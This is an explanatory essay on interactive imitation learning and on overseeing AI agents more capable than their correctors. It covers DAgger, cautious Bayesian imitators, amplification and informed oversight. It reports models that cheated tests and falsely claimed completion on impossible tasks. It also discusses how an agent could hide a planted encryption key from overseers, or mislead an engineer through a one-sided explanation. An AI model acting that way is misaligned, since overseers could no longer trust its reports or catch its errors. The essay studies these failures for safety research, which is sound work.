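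Developers could base the 1,000 imitators on ten different volunteers, with 100 copies of each. If copies of the same person always agree but different people decide independently, the copies of at least five volunteers would have to join, which has a probability of about one in 40 million. That would be a large improvement over using a single volunteer. But the volunteers might not decide independently, since the same argument or grievance could sway all of them. One network trained to imitate all ten could also make the same mistake about each.

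### What further recordings could show

Researchers could collect some of the missing evidence. Volunteers could manage a simulated company that pauses between decisions, and the researchers could compare how they act in the first week and a year later. Other volunteers could make choices that a program would repeat in 1,000 separate accounts, to show whether people become more careful when each decision is multiplied. These experiments would reduce the imitator's uncertainty about how people would act if they had more time to think between events or if their decisions were copied, even if nobody could reproduce the full situation.

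Great power is harder to study. Historical records describe many rulers, but most had sought power, and others could usually overthrow them. Volunteers given power in a game know that it is a game. To observe someone nobody could stop, researchers would have to give a person that much power, which is the danger they are trying to avoid.

If such studies found that many people abuse power, adding the results to the training data would make the imitator copy that abuse more accurately. Developers could still use the findings to choose demonstrators, by excluding people who behaved badly when they had a little power. They would be assuming that how people behave with a little power predicts how they would behave with far more.

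Developers can also write examples of good behaviour in positions that no person has held. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AIs to the training data, especially to show traits that human characters seldom show. They cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of good AI behaviour to a model's early training led to a better-behaved assistant, and adding descriptions of bad behaviour led to a worse one. But the writer of such a story has no experience of the situation it describes, such as running a thousand copies at once. An imitator trained on the story would copy the writer's idea of how an AI should behave, so its safety would depend on whether that idea was right.

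## Asking the demonstrator for help during operation

In interactive imitation, the demonstrator gives advice in the states the imitator reaches, so engineers do not have to guess which mistakes it will make. The demonstrator has to be available while the imitator learns, and in some versions for as long as it operates.

### DAgger

The best-known method is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which Ross and colleagues introduced. It works in rounds:

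1. The demonstrator performs the task, and the engineers train a first policy on the recordings, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The engineers let the policy act and store the states that it reaches.
3. The demonstrator labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The engineers add the labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole collection.
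5. They repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the early rounds, the engineers may let the demonstrator choose some actions. This keeps a poor first policy from filling the data with states that a better policy would never reach.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart that strays too far falls off. A person supplied the steering. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more recorded laps, because the laps were nearly identical and didn't show how to recover from mistakes. DAgger used one lap, about 1,000 states, in each round, and after 15 rounds its kart never fell off.

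Another test of DAgger used Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the demonstrator. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle, so a Mario trained by behaviour cloning often got stuck against one. DAgger's Mario got stuck in the early rounds too, but the planner labelled those states and Mario learned to get free.

DAgger's guarantee comes from the way it collects data. Each round tests a policy on states that this policy reached itself. Over enough rounds, the average error of these policies approaches $\epsilon_N$, the error of the single policy that best fits the states from all $N$ rounds. At least one policy must do as well as the average, so it disagrees with the demonstrator about $T\epsilon_N$ times in a run of $T$ steps. Each disagreement costs at most $\mu$, the recoverability parameter, which gives

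$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + \mu T \epsilon_N + O(1)$$

The last term does not grow with $T$. The proof needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to $\mu T$, far more than the kart experiment needed. It also assumes a strongly convex loss, which the simple linear models in these experiments had but neural networks generally do not have.

Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and the error rate is 0.001. If one wrong action adds at most 20 to the total loss, DAgger's extra loss is at most about 20, while the limit for behaviour cloning at the same error rate is 1,000. But if one wrong action can ruin the rest of the run, DAgger's limit is also about 1,000, so it has no advantage in the worst case.

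The guarantee is also weak for rare catastrophes. If only catastrophes are counted, the added risk is at most $T\epsilon_N$. In this example that equals 1, which is uninformative because no probability can exceed 1. For the guarantee to limit the added risk to one in a billion per run, the imitator could disagree with the demonstrator in at most one state in a trillion.

### An imitator that asks before it acts

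DAgger also lets the imitator make its mistakes before the demonstrator corrects them. When the kart fell off the track, the game put it back in the middle. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) considers a world that never restarts. Its example is a sales representative who emails potential clients. Nobody can restart a relationship with a real client, and no simulation could cover everything clients might need.

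Their Bayesian imitator has no separate training phase and updates the weights of its models of the demonstrator whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step, it ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight of that model and all those ranked above it. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it. The remaining probability is the chance of a query, in which the demonstrator chooses the action. Cohen and colleagues later suggested this cautious rule for restraining a reinforcement learning agent.

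Suppose an office assistant has four models of what its demonstrator does with a customer's old file, and $\alpha$ is 0.005:

| Model | Weight | Keep the file | Ask the customer | Delete the file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.900 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 0.090 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.009 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| D (not kept) | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Imitator acting alone | | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

The probabilities of the actions the imitator takes on its own add up to 0.7, so it queries the demonstrator the remaining 30% of the time. It never deletes the file on its own, because model A is plausible and predicts that the demonstrator would not delete it.

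With an $\alpha$ of 0.0005, the imitator would also keep model D. No action has a positive probability under all four models, so the imitator would always ask. If the demonstrator then kept the file, model D would be wrong and its weight would fall to zero. Similarly, one query after an unprecedented event can refute the hypothesis that the human turns harmful after that event. The imitator still has to keep asking, because other hypotheses will make predictions about other new events.

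### What the theorems guarantee

The safety of this design depends on the true model of the demonstrator staying among the kept models. If $w$ is the weight the true model had at the start, Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{the imitator always keeps the true model}) \ge 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}$$

The formula holds because the reciprocal of the true model's weight does not rise on average, even though the weight itself can fall through bad luck. The reciprocal starts at $1/w$, so the probability that it ever exceeds $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/w$. The imitator can drop the true model only if the reciprocal exceeds $1/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is a thousandth of $w$, the imitator keeps the true model forever with a probability of at least 99.9%.

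The imitator must drop the true model before it can choose an action that the demonstrator would never choose. The probability that the imitator ever causes an event that the demonstrator could not cause is therefore at most $\alpha/w$, however long it runs. The corresponding limit for behaviour cloning applied to each run separately and was small only with a huge number of recordings. Here, a smaller $\alpha$ lowers the limit directly, but the imitator makes more queries.

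An imitator that always asked would meet this guarantee trivially, so the number of queries matters. Let $\theta_t$ be the probability of a query at step $t$, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues show that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le s, \qquad \text{where } s = \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

The sum is finite even though the run never ends, so the probability of a query must eventually become small, but the queries need not stop. If the query probability $\theta_t$ fell as $1/\sqrt{t}$, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the imitator would still make about 2,000 queries in its first million steps.

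Events that the demonstrator might cause, but very rarely, are harder to control. Suppose every plausible model gives some action a probability of 0.001, but the models disagree completely about everything else. The imitator takes that action on its own with probability 0.001 and otherwise asks the demonstrator, who also takes it with probability 0.001. The action's total probability is almost 0.002. In general, a step can multiply an action's probability by at most $1+\theta_t$, but these factors compound over a run.

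Cohen and colleagues use the limit on queries to control this growth. Let $p$ be the probability that the demonstrator would cause a bad event within $t$ steps. Let $x$ be the probability that the imitator causes it while keeping the true model. Their proof gives

$$x\,\exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{t^2 s}{x}\right)^{1/3}\right) \le p$$

As $p$ approaches zero, $x$ must too, so sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely. But $x$ falls far more slowly than $p$, and the inequality gives no useful limit unless $p$ is below $e^{-(t^2 s)^{1/3}}$.

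### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tested their imitator in a simulation of an expensive travel agency. An employee recommends restaurants to three clients, and each recommendation specifies four features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible models of the employee. A client leaves when the recommendations fit some other set of preferences more than 100 times better than the client's own, so a client who always wants a Michelin star leaves after one recommendation without it.

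In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps each, the imitator queried the employee about 487 times on average, and no client left. A recommendation was due in three-eighths of the steps on average, so the employee chose only about 4% of the recommendations.

The theorem guarantees almost nothing about the number of queries here. There are 17 possible actions, and $\alpha$ was $10^{-14}$. If all the models start with equal weight, the limit on the sum of cubed query probabilities is

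$$s = 17 \times 10^{42} \times (24 \times 531{,}441 + 12) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{50}$$

Even an imitator that asked at every step would reach a sum of only 32,768. The limit on rare events is just as uninformative, because it rules nothing out unless the employee's own probability of causing the event is below about $e^{-6\times10^{19}}$. The guarantee is much better for events that the employee could never cause. Since $\alpha/w$ is about $5\times10^{-9}$, the imitator causes such an event with a probability of at most about one in 190 million over its whole life.

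The simulation therefore suggests that the imitator can ask far less often than its theorem allows. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether a better limit is possible. They suggest having the demonstrator make all the choices at first, so that the true model starts with a larger weight. That would help a great deal but perhaps not enough, because $s$ would still be about 8 trillion if the true model began with a weight of one half and $\alpha$ was a thousandth of that.

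### What the guarantees assume

Realizability held in the travel agency because the employee was a program that exactly matched one of the 531,441 models. Cohen and colleagues admit that this assumption is often unrealistic for a real demonstrator. If the true model is missing from the list, the remaining models may all predict the same action when the demonstrator would not take it, and the imitator then takes that action without asking.

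A longer list makes this less likely but increases the number of queries. One list that Cohen and colleagues consider contains every program of a certain speed and gives longer programs less weight. Suppose the shortest program that acts exactly as a particular person does is a million bits long. Its starting weight is about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$, and $\alpha$ must be even smaller. The limit $s$ then has more than 1.2 million digits. The number of queries need not be this large in practice, but the theorem allows an imitator to ask at every step for as long as anyone uses it.

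Developers also have to choose $\alpha$ without knowing $w$, since they don't know which model is true. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below $w$, but they have no general method for estimating $w$. The imitator may discard the true model if $\alpha$ is too high, and it asks for help too often if $\alpha$ is too low.

The results on rare events also hold only if the world is *fair*, meaning that it responds to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it. A real client might violate this condition by objecting to hearing from a machine or by trying to trick it. The demonstrator must also be fair, choosing as they would have if they had been acting all along. In the simulation, the employee received about one query every 67 steps. A person consulted that rarely might stop following a client's affairs and answer less carefully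 than if they had handled every message.

Finally, in the mathematical model, nothing changes until the demonstrator answers. An imitator handling email can wait an hour for help, but one driving a car toward a junction would need to ask early enough for the person to understand the situation and respond, or have a safe way to stop.

### How well people label a machine's states

Both DAgger and the cautious imitator depend on good answers from the demonstrator. *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people can give them. It compared *human-centric* sampling, in which a person controls the robot, with *robot-centric* sampling, the kind DAgger uses, in which the robot acts and the person says afterwards what it should have done.

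Ten students at Berkeley used two methods to teach a robot arm to push one object at least 10 cm away from three others. For both methods, each student first gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller. In the human-centric method, they then gave 40 more demonstrations the same way. In the robot-centric method, they instead watched 40 of the robot's attempts at half speed and used a mouse to mark the movement it should have made. The trained robots succeeded in about 60% of tests with human-centric data and about 40% with robot-centric data.

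Laskey and colleagues found evidence that the labels were inconsistent. Five of the participants controlled the robot and then tried to give matching labels through the video interface. The correlation between their commands and their labels was 0.60 for rotation and only 0.22 for moving the arm in or out, where 1 is a perfect match. People controlling a robot see the effect of each command and adjust the next one, while someone labelling a video has to imagine that effect.

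The comparison was small, and a mouse may be a worse tool than a game controller. The robot-centric data was also harder to learn from, because it included many positions where the robot had to back up or turn sharply. The robots trained on it made larger errors on held-out data, averaging 3.4 mm instead of 2.1 mm for in-and-out movement.

Laskey and colleagues separated some of these causes by using a computer program as the demonstrator in 100 small grid worlds. DAgger did better than behaviour cloning when the imitator was a linear model that could not represent the demonstrator's policy. With a much more flexible model, both methods reached the demonstrator's performance equally fast. DAgger's benefit may therefore be small when realizability roughly holds. Foster and colleagues' result on whole runs also suggests this.

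They also proved that DAgger can settle on the wrong policy even with unlimited data. Their example is a racing car that reaches a fork between a paved road and a muddy track. If the first policy takes the muddy track, the demonstrator marks that choice as wrong, but nearly all the other labels are about driving in mud. A policy that drives well in mud will agree with the demonstrator almost everywhere it goes, and it may keep taking the wrong road. The imitator in the proof can represent only two very simple policies, and a more flexible one could learn both to take the paved road and to drive well in mud. The problem still matters for safety, because one disastrous choice among thousands of good ones barely changes the average error.

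### Learning when to ask

Instead of labelling videos, people can watch the imitator and take control when it goes wrong. This lets them feel how the controls respond, but they have to pay attention constantly. Researchers have therefore looked for practical rules that let the imitator decide when to hand over control.

A common method is to train several networks on the same data and have the agent ask for help when their proposed actions differ by more than a fixed amount. This resembles the rule of Cohen and colleagues, but a few networks are a poor substitute for every plausible model, because they can all make the same mistake. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) gives an example from a driving simulator. When the car in front suddenly turned right, the demonstrator judged that the agent needed help, but the networks'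 disagreement stayed below the threshold, so the agent did not ask. At another point, the agent asked for help with a bend it could handle.

Their method, AIM, trains a separate network to predict when the demonstrator would want to intervene. The network gives a score $Q(s,a)$ to each action $a$ in state $s$. Training pushes the score towards $-1$ for the demonstrator's action $a_h$, and towards $+1$ for the agent's action $a_r$ if it differs too much from the demonstrator's:

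$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Q(s,a_h)+1)^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(a_r,a_h)\,(Q(s,a_r)-1)^2\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is 1 if the two actions differ by more than a set amount and 0 otherwise. Another term in the loss spreads high scores back to earlier states, so the agent can ask for help before it gets into trouble. The agent asks when its score is above a threshold, and the demonstrator stays in control until the two would choose similar actions.

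Cai and colleagues allowed each method 2,000 steps of the demonstrator's time in the driving simulator. AIM then completed 82% of test drives, close to the demonstrator's 84%. Two rules based on disagreement between networks reached 60% and 58%, and behaviour cloning reached 33%. When the demonstrator watched throughout and took over as needed, the agent reached 61%. AIM reached only 57% without the term that spreads scores to earlier states.

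Cai and colleagues used a trained network as the demonstrator in these tests because trials with people take a long time and vary a lot. The network always answered immediately and never lost concentration, so the results don't show how AIM would work with people.

AIM's threshold also limits how far anyone could rely on the method for safety. Cai and colleagues set it so that 5% of the states the agent has visited on its own score above it. If a tenth of those states were dangerous, at least half of the dangerous ones would fall below the threshold. A fixed threshold would avoid this problem, but the scores come from a network trained on earlier states. In a completely new kind of state, the scores may be as unreliable as the agent's actions. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee avoids this difficulty only by assuming that the true model is on the list.

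### Corrections for large robot models

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, uses human corrections to train a robot model that takes in camera images and written instructions and produces movements. $\pi^*_{0.6}$ (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model learned to fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. An operator watches some of the attempts and takes over the controls when the robot is about to fail or needs to recover from a mistake. This avoids having a person label every command afterwards. The robot's arms receive 50 commands a second and an attempt at making an espresso can last 200 seconds, so one attempt could require up to 10,000 labels.

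The robot model learns from its own attempts as well as from the operator's corrections. After each attempt, people record whether it succeeded, and a second network learns to estimate how much longer the robot needs to finish the task. The engineers use these estimates to mark each of the robot's own actions as good or bad. They always mark the operator's corrections as good because they assume the operator is right. The robot model then trains on all the data with these marks, and is instructed to produce good actions when in use.

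Amin and colleagues did not rely on corrections alone, because an operator who takes over disrupts the robot's work, and even experts do not intervene with consistent quality. An operator can show the robot how to avoid dropping a part of the espresso machine, but cannot easily show it how to do everything slightly faster. They therefore used corrections mainly for large mistakes and for behaviour that the robot would not discover on its own.

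On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled the number of successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break. These gains come from corrections and reinforcement learning together, so we can't tell from them how much the corrections contributed.

### Able teachers for language agents

Language agents can also get corrections from a stronger model, which takes the demonstrator's place. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* for agents that fix software bugs. These agents may take up to 80 turns to read files, run tests and write a patch. The researchers found that the states of a weaker "student" model moved further from those of the stronger "expert" as a run went on.

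To get corrections for these states, Lauffer and colleagues let the student start each task and had the expert take over at a random point within the first 30 turns. In one run, the student spent 29 turns looking for a bug without finding it. The expert then found the bug, wrote a patch and tested it. The researchers kept only the runs in which the final program passed all its tests, and trained the student only on the expert's part of those runs.

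This differs from DAgger, where the expert labels every state along the student's own path. Here the expert's later turns follow from its own earlier ones, so DAgger's guarantee does not apply. The advantage is that each run finishes, and the engineers can check whether the corrections worked.

Students trained on these corrections solved more problems in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, than students trained on complete expert runs. The relative improvement was 14% for a model with 7 billion parameters and 13% for one with 32 billion. The larger model solved 40.0% of the problems. An earlier model of the same size, trained on about as many complete runs, solved 36.4% when Lauffer and colleagues tested it, but its developers had reported 40.2%. The comparison of the two training methods within the study is therefore better evidence than the comparison with other published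 models.

Students often got into loops, such as reading the same files over and over, and some of these runs still ended in a patch that passed the tests. Training on them could make a student much worse, so Lauffer and colleagues removed any run that contained the same action three times in a row or at least 20 file-reading commands in a row.

The expert also was not told that another model had taken the earlier turns. This may have affected its corrections, because the models Tsui tested corrected mistakes in their own output less often than mistakes that came from a user. Researchers could test this by telling the expert in half of the runs that a weaker model had done the work so far, then comparing how often it went back to undo something.

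*On-policy distillation* stays closer to DAgger. The student writes a text, and the teacher model calculates its own probabilities for the next token at every point in that text. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Labelling 1,000 tokens this way would exhaust a person, but a network can do it in a single pass. *Branching On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites DAgger, the work of Lauffer and colleagues, and research on "length inflation", a problem with this kind of training.

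Replacing the human demonstrator with a teacher model removes much of the effort of asking for help and much of the inconsistency that Laskey and colleagues found in people. But the student's safety then depends on the teacher's. The method also needs a teacher that is better at the task than the student, which developers of the most capable model don't have.

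## Correcting an agent more capable than its corrector

Developers of the most capable agent in existence have to get corrections for it from people or weaker models. For example, an agent might write and maintain a hospital group's billing software, which has two million lines of code that no person has read. One engineer is responsible for the software and can overrule the agent at any time.

Interactive correction needs four things to keep such an agent safe:

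1. The agent asks for help at the right time.
2. The engineer understands the state well enough to give a good answer.
3. The answer is one that the agent can learn to imitate.
4. The answer comes before the harm is irreversible.

The kart trained with DAgger had little trouble with these problems. A person could see where the kart was going wrong, and the game put it back on the track whenever it fell off.

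### Asking at the right time

The cautious imitator of Cohen and colleagues asks the demonstrator for help when its models of the demonstrator disagree. This protects against mispredicting the demonstrator, but not against the demonstrator being wrong. Suppose the billing agent is about to delete an old table of insurance codes. Its network has learned that the refund module still reads the table, but the engineer doesn't know this and has approved every similar clean-up so far. All the agent's models therefore correctly predict that the engineer would approve, so the agent deletes the table without asking and refunds stop working.

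To ask at the right time, the agent would have to recognise states in which the engineer's answer would be wrong. Training it to imitate the engineer doesn't teach it to do that.

In very unfamiliar states, the models may disagree about nearly everything, so the agent asks for help too often. If it makes 1,000 decisions an hour and asks about 1% of them, the engineer gets ten questions an hour. At 20 minutes each, those questions would keep more than three engineers busy.

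A more capable agent does not necessarily admit when it is stuck. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) cites developers' tests on coding tasks, some of them impossible. An agent given an impossible task should report the problem, but Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Neither model is a pure imitator, so these figures don't measure how often an imitator would hide a failure.

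Developers can also take the decision away from the agent by running an automatic check on each step and calling a person only when necessary. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) presents an algorithm for this, Selective Strong Verification, which limits how often the automatic check would disagree with a stronger one on the steps that the automatic check decides alone. The aim is to match the reliability of using the strong check on every step while using it on only a small fraction of them. But if the strong check is the engineer's judgement, the system can at best match an engineer who reviews everything, and that engineer would have approved the deletion.

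### Understanding the state

At 500 lines an hour, the engineer would need 4,000 hours, or about two working years, to read the billing software once. If the agent changes 20,000 lines a day, each day's changes take another 40 hours to read. The engineer therefore has to rely on tests, summaries and samples.

How much this matters depends on what the engineer has to judge. Bowkis and colleagues call a task *crisp* if it has a clear standard of success, and *fuzzy* if it doesn't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. People can tell whether a picture contains a bus, for instance, even if they can't define a bus precisely. The difficult cases are fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues discuss AI agents that do alignment research, but software raises similar problems. Whether the billing program passes its tests is a crisp question, but the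 engineer may be badly wrong about the fuzzy question of whether its design will still be safe after five more years of changes.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect an agent's errors to be harder for reviewers to catch than a human colleague's. An agent can make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers may not think to look for them. For instance, a research agent might put the word "scheming" in a test file's name, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents also produce work faster than people can carefully review it, and they may come to rely on arguments that people cannot follow.

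Learning from corrections also changes which errors are left. If the agent makes 100 errors a week, the engineer might notice 90 of them. After training on the corrections, the agent might make only 4.5 errors a week of the kind the engineer notices, but still make the other ten. The total falls from 100 to 14.5, but the share the engineer catches falls from 90% to 31%, and just as many errors get through as before. An imitator may even learn to make more of the unnoticed errors, because it treats whatever the engineer leaves alone as correct.

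The engineer could use other models as checkers. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap* (2025) looks at how to combine several weak checkers to pick the best of many sampled answers. On their own, such checkers often give noisy, inconsistent scores and accept many wrong answers. Adding more checkers helps little if they all rely on the same misleading summary.

### Corrections the agent cannot copy

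A teacher's correct answer can still mislead the agent if it depends on information the agent doesn't have. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting difference between teacher and agent the *imitation gap*.

In one of their examples, an agent has to choose one of four doors. The first is locked, and opening it with the right code earns 1 point. The other three are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each time, earns 2 points, and the other two cost 2 points each. The teacher knows which door is the good one and always opens it. The student sees only that the teacher opens each of the three unlocked doors equally often, so it learns to pick one of them at random. Its average score is

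$$\frac{2-2-2}{3} = -\frac{2}{3}$$

The student could have earned 1 point every time by learning the code, but the teacher never demonstrates that.

Weihs and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If $o$ is what the student observes and $s$ is the full state, a student that can learn any policy based on its observations ends up with

$$\hat{\pi}(o) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi^*(s) \mid \text{the student observes } o\bigr]$$

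Training with the logarithmic loss makes the student average the teacher's behaviour over all the states it cannot tell apart.

The averaging can make an imitator dangerous even when the person it imitates is careful. Suppose the engineer learns by telephone which clinics have closed and deletes their accounts, 30 out of 100, without a mistake. The agent doesn't hear the calls, and the accounts of open and closed clinics look the same to it. If it imitates the engineer perfectly, it deletes each account with 30% probability, including those of open clinics, which the engineer would never delete.

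More recordings don't help, because they contain the same mixture of decisions. Labelling the states the agent itself reaches doesn't help either, because the labels still depend on the telephone calls. Instead, the engineer could give the agent a written note of each call, or the agent could ask before every deletion for as long as it operates.

The gap can also make an agent very slow. In another of Weihs and colleagues' examples, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor with the goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student can see only a short distance, so it moves left or right at random until it gets near one end. If each end is 20 steps away and the student sees one step ahead, it takes about 381 steps on average to reach the goal. It would need about 39 if it walked to one end and then, if necessary, to the other.

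In a two-dimensional version of this task, students learned better policies from teachers whose view was closest to their own, so the best-informed teacher is not always the best one to imitate. *Impossibly Good Experts and How to Follow Them* (Walsman, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls experts "impossibly good" when their extra information lets them earn more reward than any policy without it could. A learner that lacks this information cannot reproduce what such an expert does.

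Engineers still use these experts because they are convenient. In a simulator, a program can read the whole map and calculate the shortest route. *To Distill or Decide* (Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2025) reports that copying a teacher with information hidden from the learner takes less computation than training the learner by reinforcement learning without that information.

Weihs and colleagues address this by training an extra network to predict the teacher's action from what the student observes. The student mainly imitates where this network predicts the action confidently, and mainly learns from rewards elsewhere. On tasks in simulated worlds, the method did better than imitation alone, reinforcement learning alone, and simpler combinations of the two. Walsman and colleagues likewise add the environment's rewards when the expert is unsuitable for imitation. Both methods therefore give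 up imitation, and the safety argument that goes with it, in the states where imitation fails.

### When the agent sees more than the engineer

The billing agent also has more information than the engineer, because it has processed all two million lines and the engineer has read only a one-page summary. In principle, the agent can copy the engineer's decisions exactly if it knows what was in the summary and ignores everything else, but then its decisions won't use any of the information that the summary left out.

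If ten of every 1,000 changes contain a flaw that only the agent can detect, an engineer who approves 98% of all changes will approve 9.8 of those ten on average, because they look ordinary to the engineer. An agent that imitates the engineer perfectly will approve just as many, even though its network contains the information needed to reject them.

Developers would probably prefer the agent to do what the engineer would do if they knew what the agent knows. But only the agent knows enough to explain the code to the engineer, and a one-sided explanation could lead the engineer to approve almost anything.

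### Correcting before it is too late

Whether the engineer can undo a mistake depends on how soon she catches it. Suppose a change to the billing software starts to mix up the payments of patients with the same name, and the hospitals keep backups for 30 days. If she notices after a week, the original records still exist, but after 45 days the last correct backup is gone. An agent that makes 200 changes a day will also have made 9,000 more by then, and some of them may depend on the faulty one.

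The engineer could hold every change in a test copy for a week before the hospitals use it. This would catch faults that appear within a week, but not those that appear only at the end of the financial year. The delay also would not help an engineer who would not recognise the fault.

Bowkis and colleagues note that science often recovers from errors of judgement because later experiments expose them. In the nineteenth century, most physicists accepted that light travels through a medium called the aether. They abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, and the delay did little serious harm. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a very powerful agent is safe, they may discover the mistake only through the harm it does after release. Bowkis and colleagues therefore argue that agents must judge such questions reliably the first time.

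### Amplification

Christiano's proposal is to make the corrector more capable as the agent improves. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes the version that uses only imitation:

1. A person answers questions with the help of a model $M$. Hubinger writes $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ for the person and the model working together.
2. Developers train $M$ to give the answers that $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ gives.
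3. The person now has a better assistant, so the two can answer harder questions. The developers return to step 1.

The person doesn't have to take part every time, because the model can answer some questions in their place, particularly those where its confidence is high. If training were perfect and continued forever, the result would be equivalent to an enormous tree of people consulting one another, which Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH".

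For the billing software, 2,000 readers could each study 1,000 lines and write a summary. Another 200 could each combine ten summaries, 20 more could combine those, and two more could combine the results into two reports for the engineer to read. None of the 2,223 people would have to read more than a person can manage. After enough rounds of training, one model could do the work of all of them.

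The hope is that all the planning in such a system comes from people, whom the developers can choose and instruct. Hubinger says the tree will be capable enough if people can always split a hard task into easier ones. The tree would fail at any important task that required a flash of insight nobody could split into easier steps.

Amplification also provides a stronger overseer. In Hubinger's version, $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ regularly inspects $M$ for dangerous behaviour, and $\mathrm{Amp}(M)$ is always at least as strong as the systems $M$ has learned to imitate. But $M$ could become stronger than those systems, for example by finding a more compact way to do what they do. Hubinger thinks this compression is necessary to keep the training practical. So amplification doesn't guarantee that the overseer stays ahead of the agent.

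### Errors that grow from round to round

Amplification can also multiply errors. Let $p_r$ be the probability that the model gives a harmful answer after $r$ rounds. In the next round, the person consults $k$ copies of it, and one harmful answer may be enough to spoil the result. Training the new model adds an imitation error of at most $\epsilon$. Therefore

$$p_{r+1} \le k\,p_r + \epsilon$$

If the person consults ten copies, and $p_0$ and $\epsilon$ are both one in a million, the limit is about 0.1% after three rounds, 1.1% after four and 11% after five. After six it exceeds 100% and so rules out nothing. If the person consulted only one copy, the limit after six rounds would be seven in a million.

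The calculation assumes that the person never notices a harmful answer. If they catch a fraction $c$ of the harmful answers, the multiplier is $k(1-c)$ instead of $k$. With ten copies, catching 95% gives a multiplier of 0.5, and the error never rises above two in a million. Catching 80% gives a multiplier of 2, so the limit on the error roughly doubles every round. The multiplier falls below 1 only if the person catches more than 90%, and whether they can do that depends on how well they understand the answers.

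As early as 2018, in *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed. The obstacles he listed as possible causes of failure included errors that amplification makes worse.

As a remedy, he proposes *reliability amplification*. Three copies of an agent each suggest an action and discuss the suggestions. Each copy then votes for every suggestion it approves of, and the system picks one of those with the most votes. If reliable copies can recognise a good suggestion, the result is bad only when at least two of the three copies fail. If the copies fail independently, this reduces an error rate $p$ to about $3p^2$, so 1% becomes 0.03%.

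Voting can outweigh the growth in errors if the copies are reliable enough. Consulting ten copies turns an error probability of $p$ into about $10p$, and voting turns that into $3(10p)^2 = 300p^2$. If we ignore new imitation errors, the error probability shrinks from round to round when $p$ starts below one in 300 and grows when it starts above that.

But copies of one network tend to make the same mistakes, and voting can't remove mistakes they share. A question may also have many good answers. If an agent chooses at random among 99 good designs and one bad one, and the copies can't agree on which designs are good, the failure rate stays at 1%. Long projects are harder still, because each copy may have a different plan. If a database change takes its first step from one plan and its second from another, the result may be worse than either plan. And if the faulty copy is much more capable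 than the others, it may persuade them to make a bad choice.

Christiano's other remedy is *informed oversight*, in which the overseer has some access to the agent's internal workings. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that an agent can be hard to oversee even when the overseer is more intelligent. The overseer wants to reward actions according to how good they really are, which works only if the agent can't predict where the overseer's estimates will be wrong.

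Intelligence may not be enough for an overseer to catch an agent's bad actions. Suppose the billing agent has to generate a random encryption key to protect patient records. If it instead used a key it had chosen in advance and could reproduce later, no overseer, however intelligent, could tell from the key alone, but one who could see how the agent produced it would know. In the exchange that MIRI published, Christiano suggests training the agent alongside a second agent that explains the first agent's actions, with the two sharing some of their weights. Nobody has shown that such explanations would be complete.

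### Aligned parts and an aligned whole

Yudkowsky argues that amplification could fail even if every part of the system were trustworthy. He adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, in which a person who speaks only English follows written rules for handling slips of paper and so produces sensible answers in Chinese without understanding them. Yudkowsky points out that the person couldn't use the rules to order the dish they wanted. Similarly, good people could carry out the steps of a harmful computation if none of them understood what it was for.

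Yudkowsky illustrates this with an example from mathematics. The people in the system each work for one day, and they know arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He asks how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method for training neural networks. He suspects they could do it only by mechanically running a program that none of them understood. They would then be unable to tell whether the program was using the method for good or ill.

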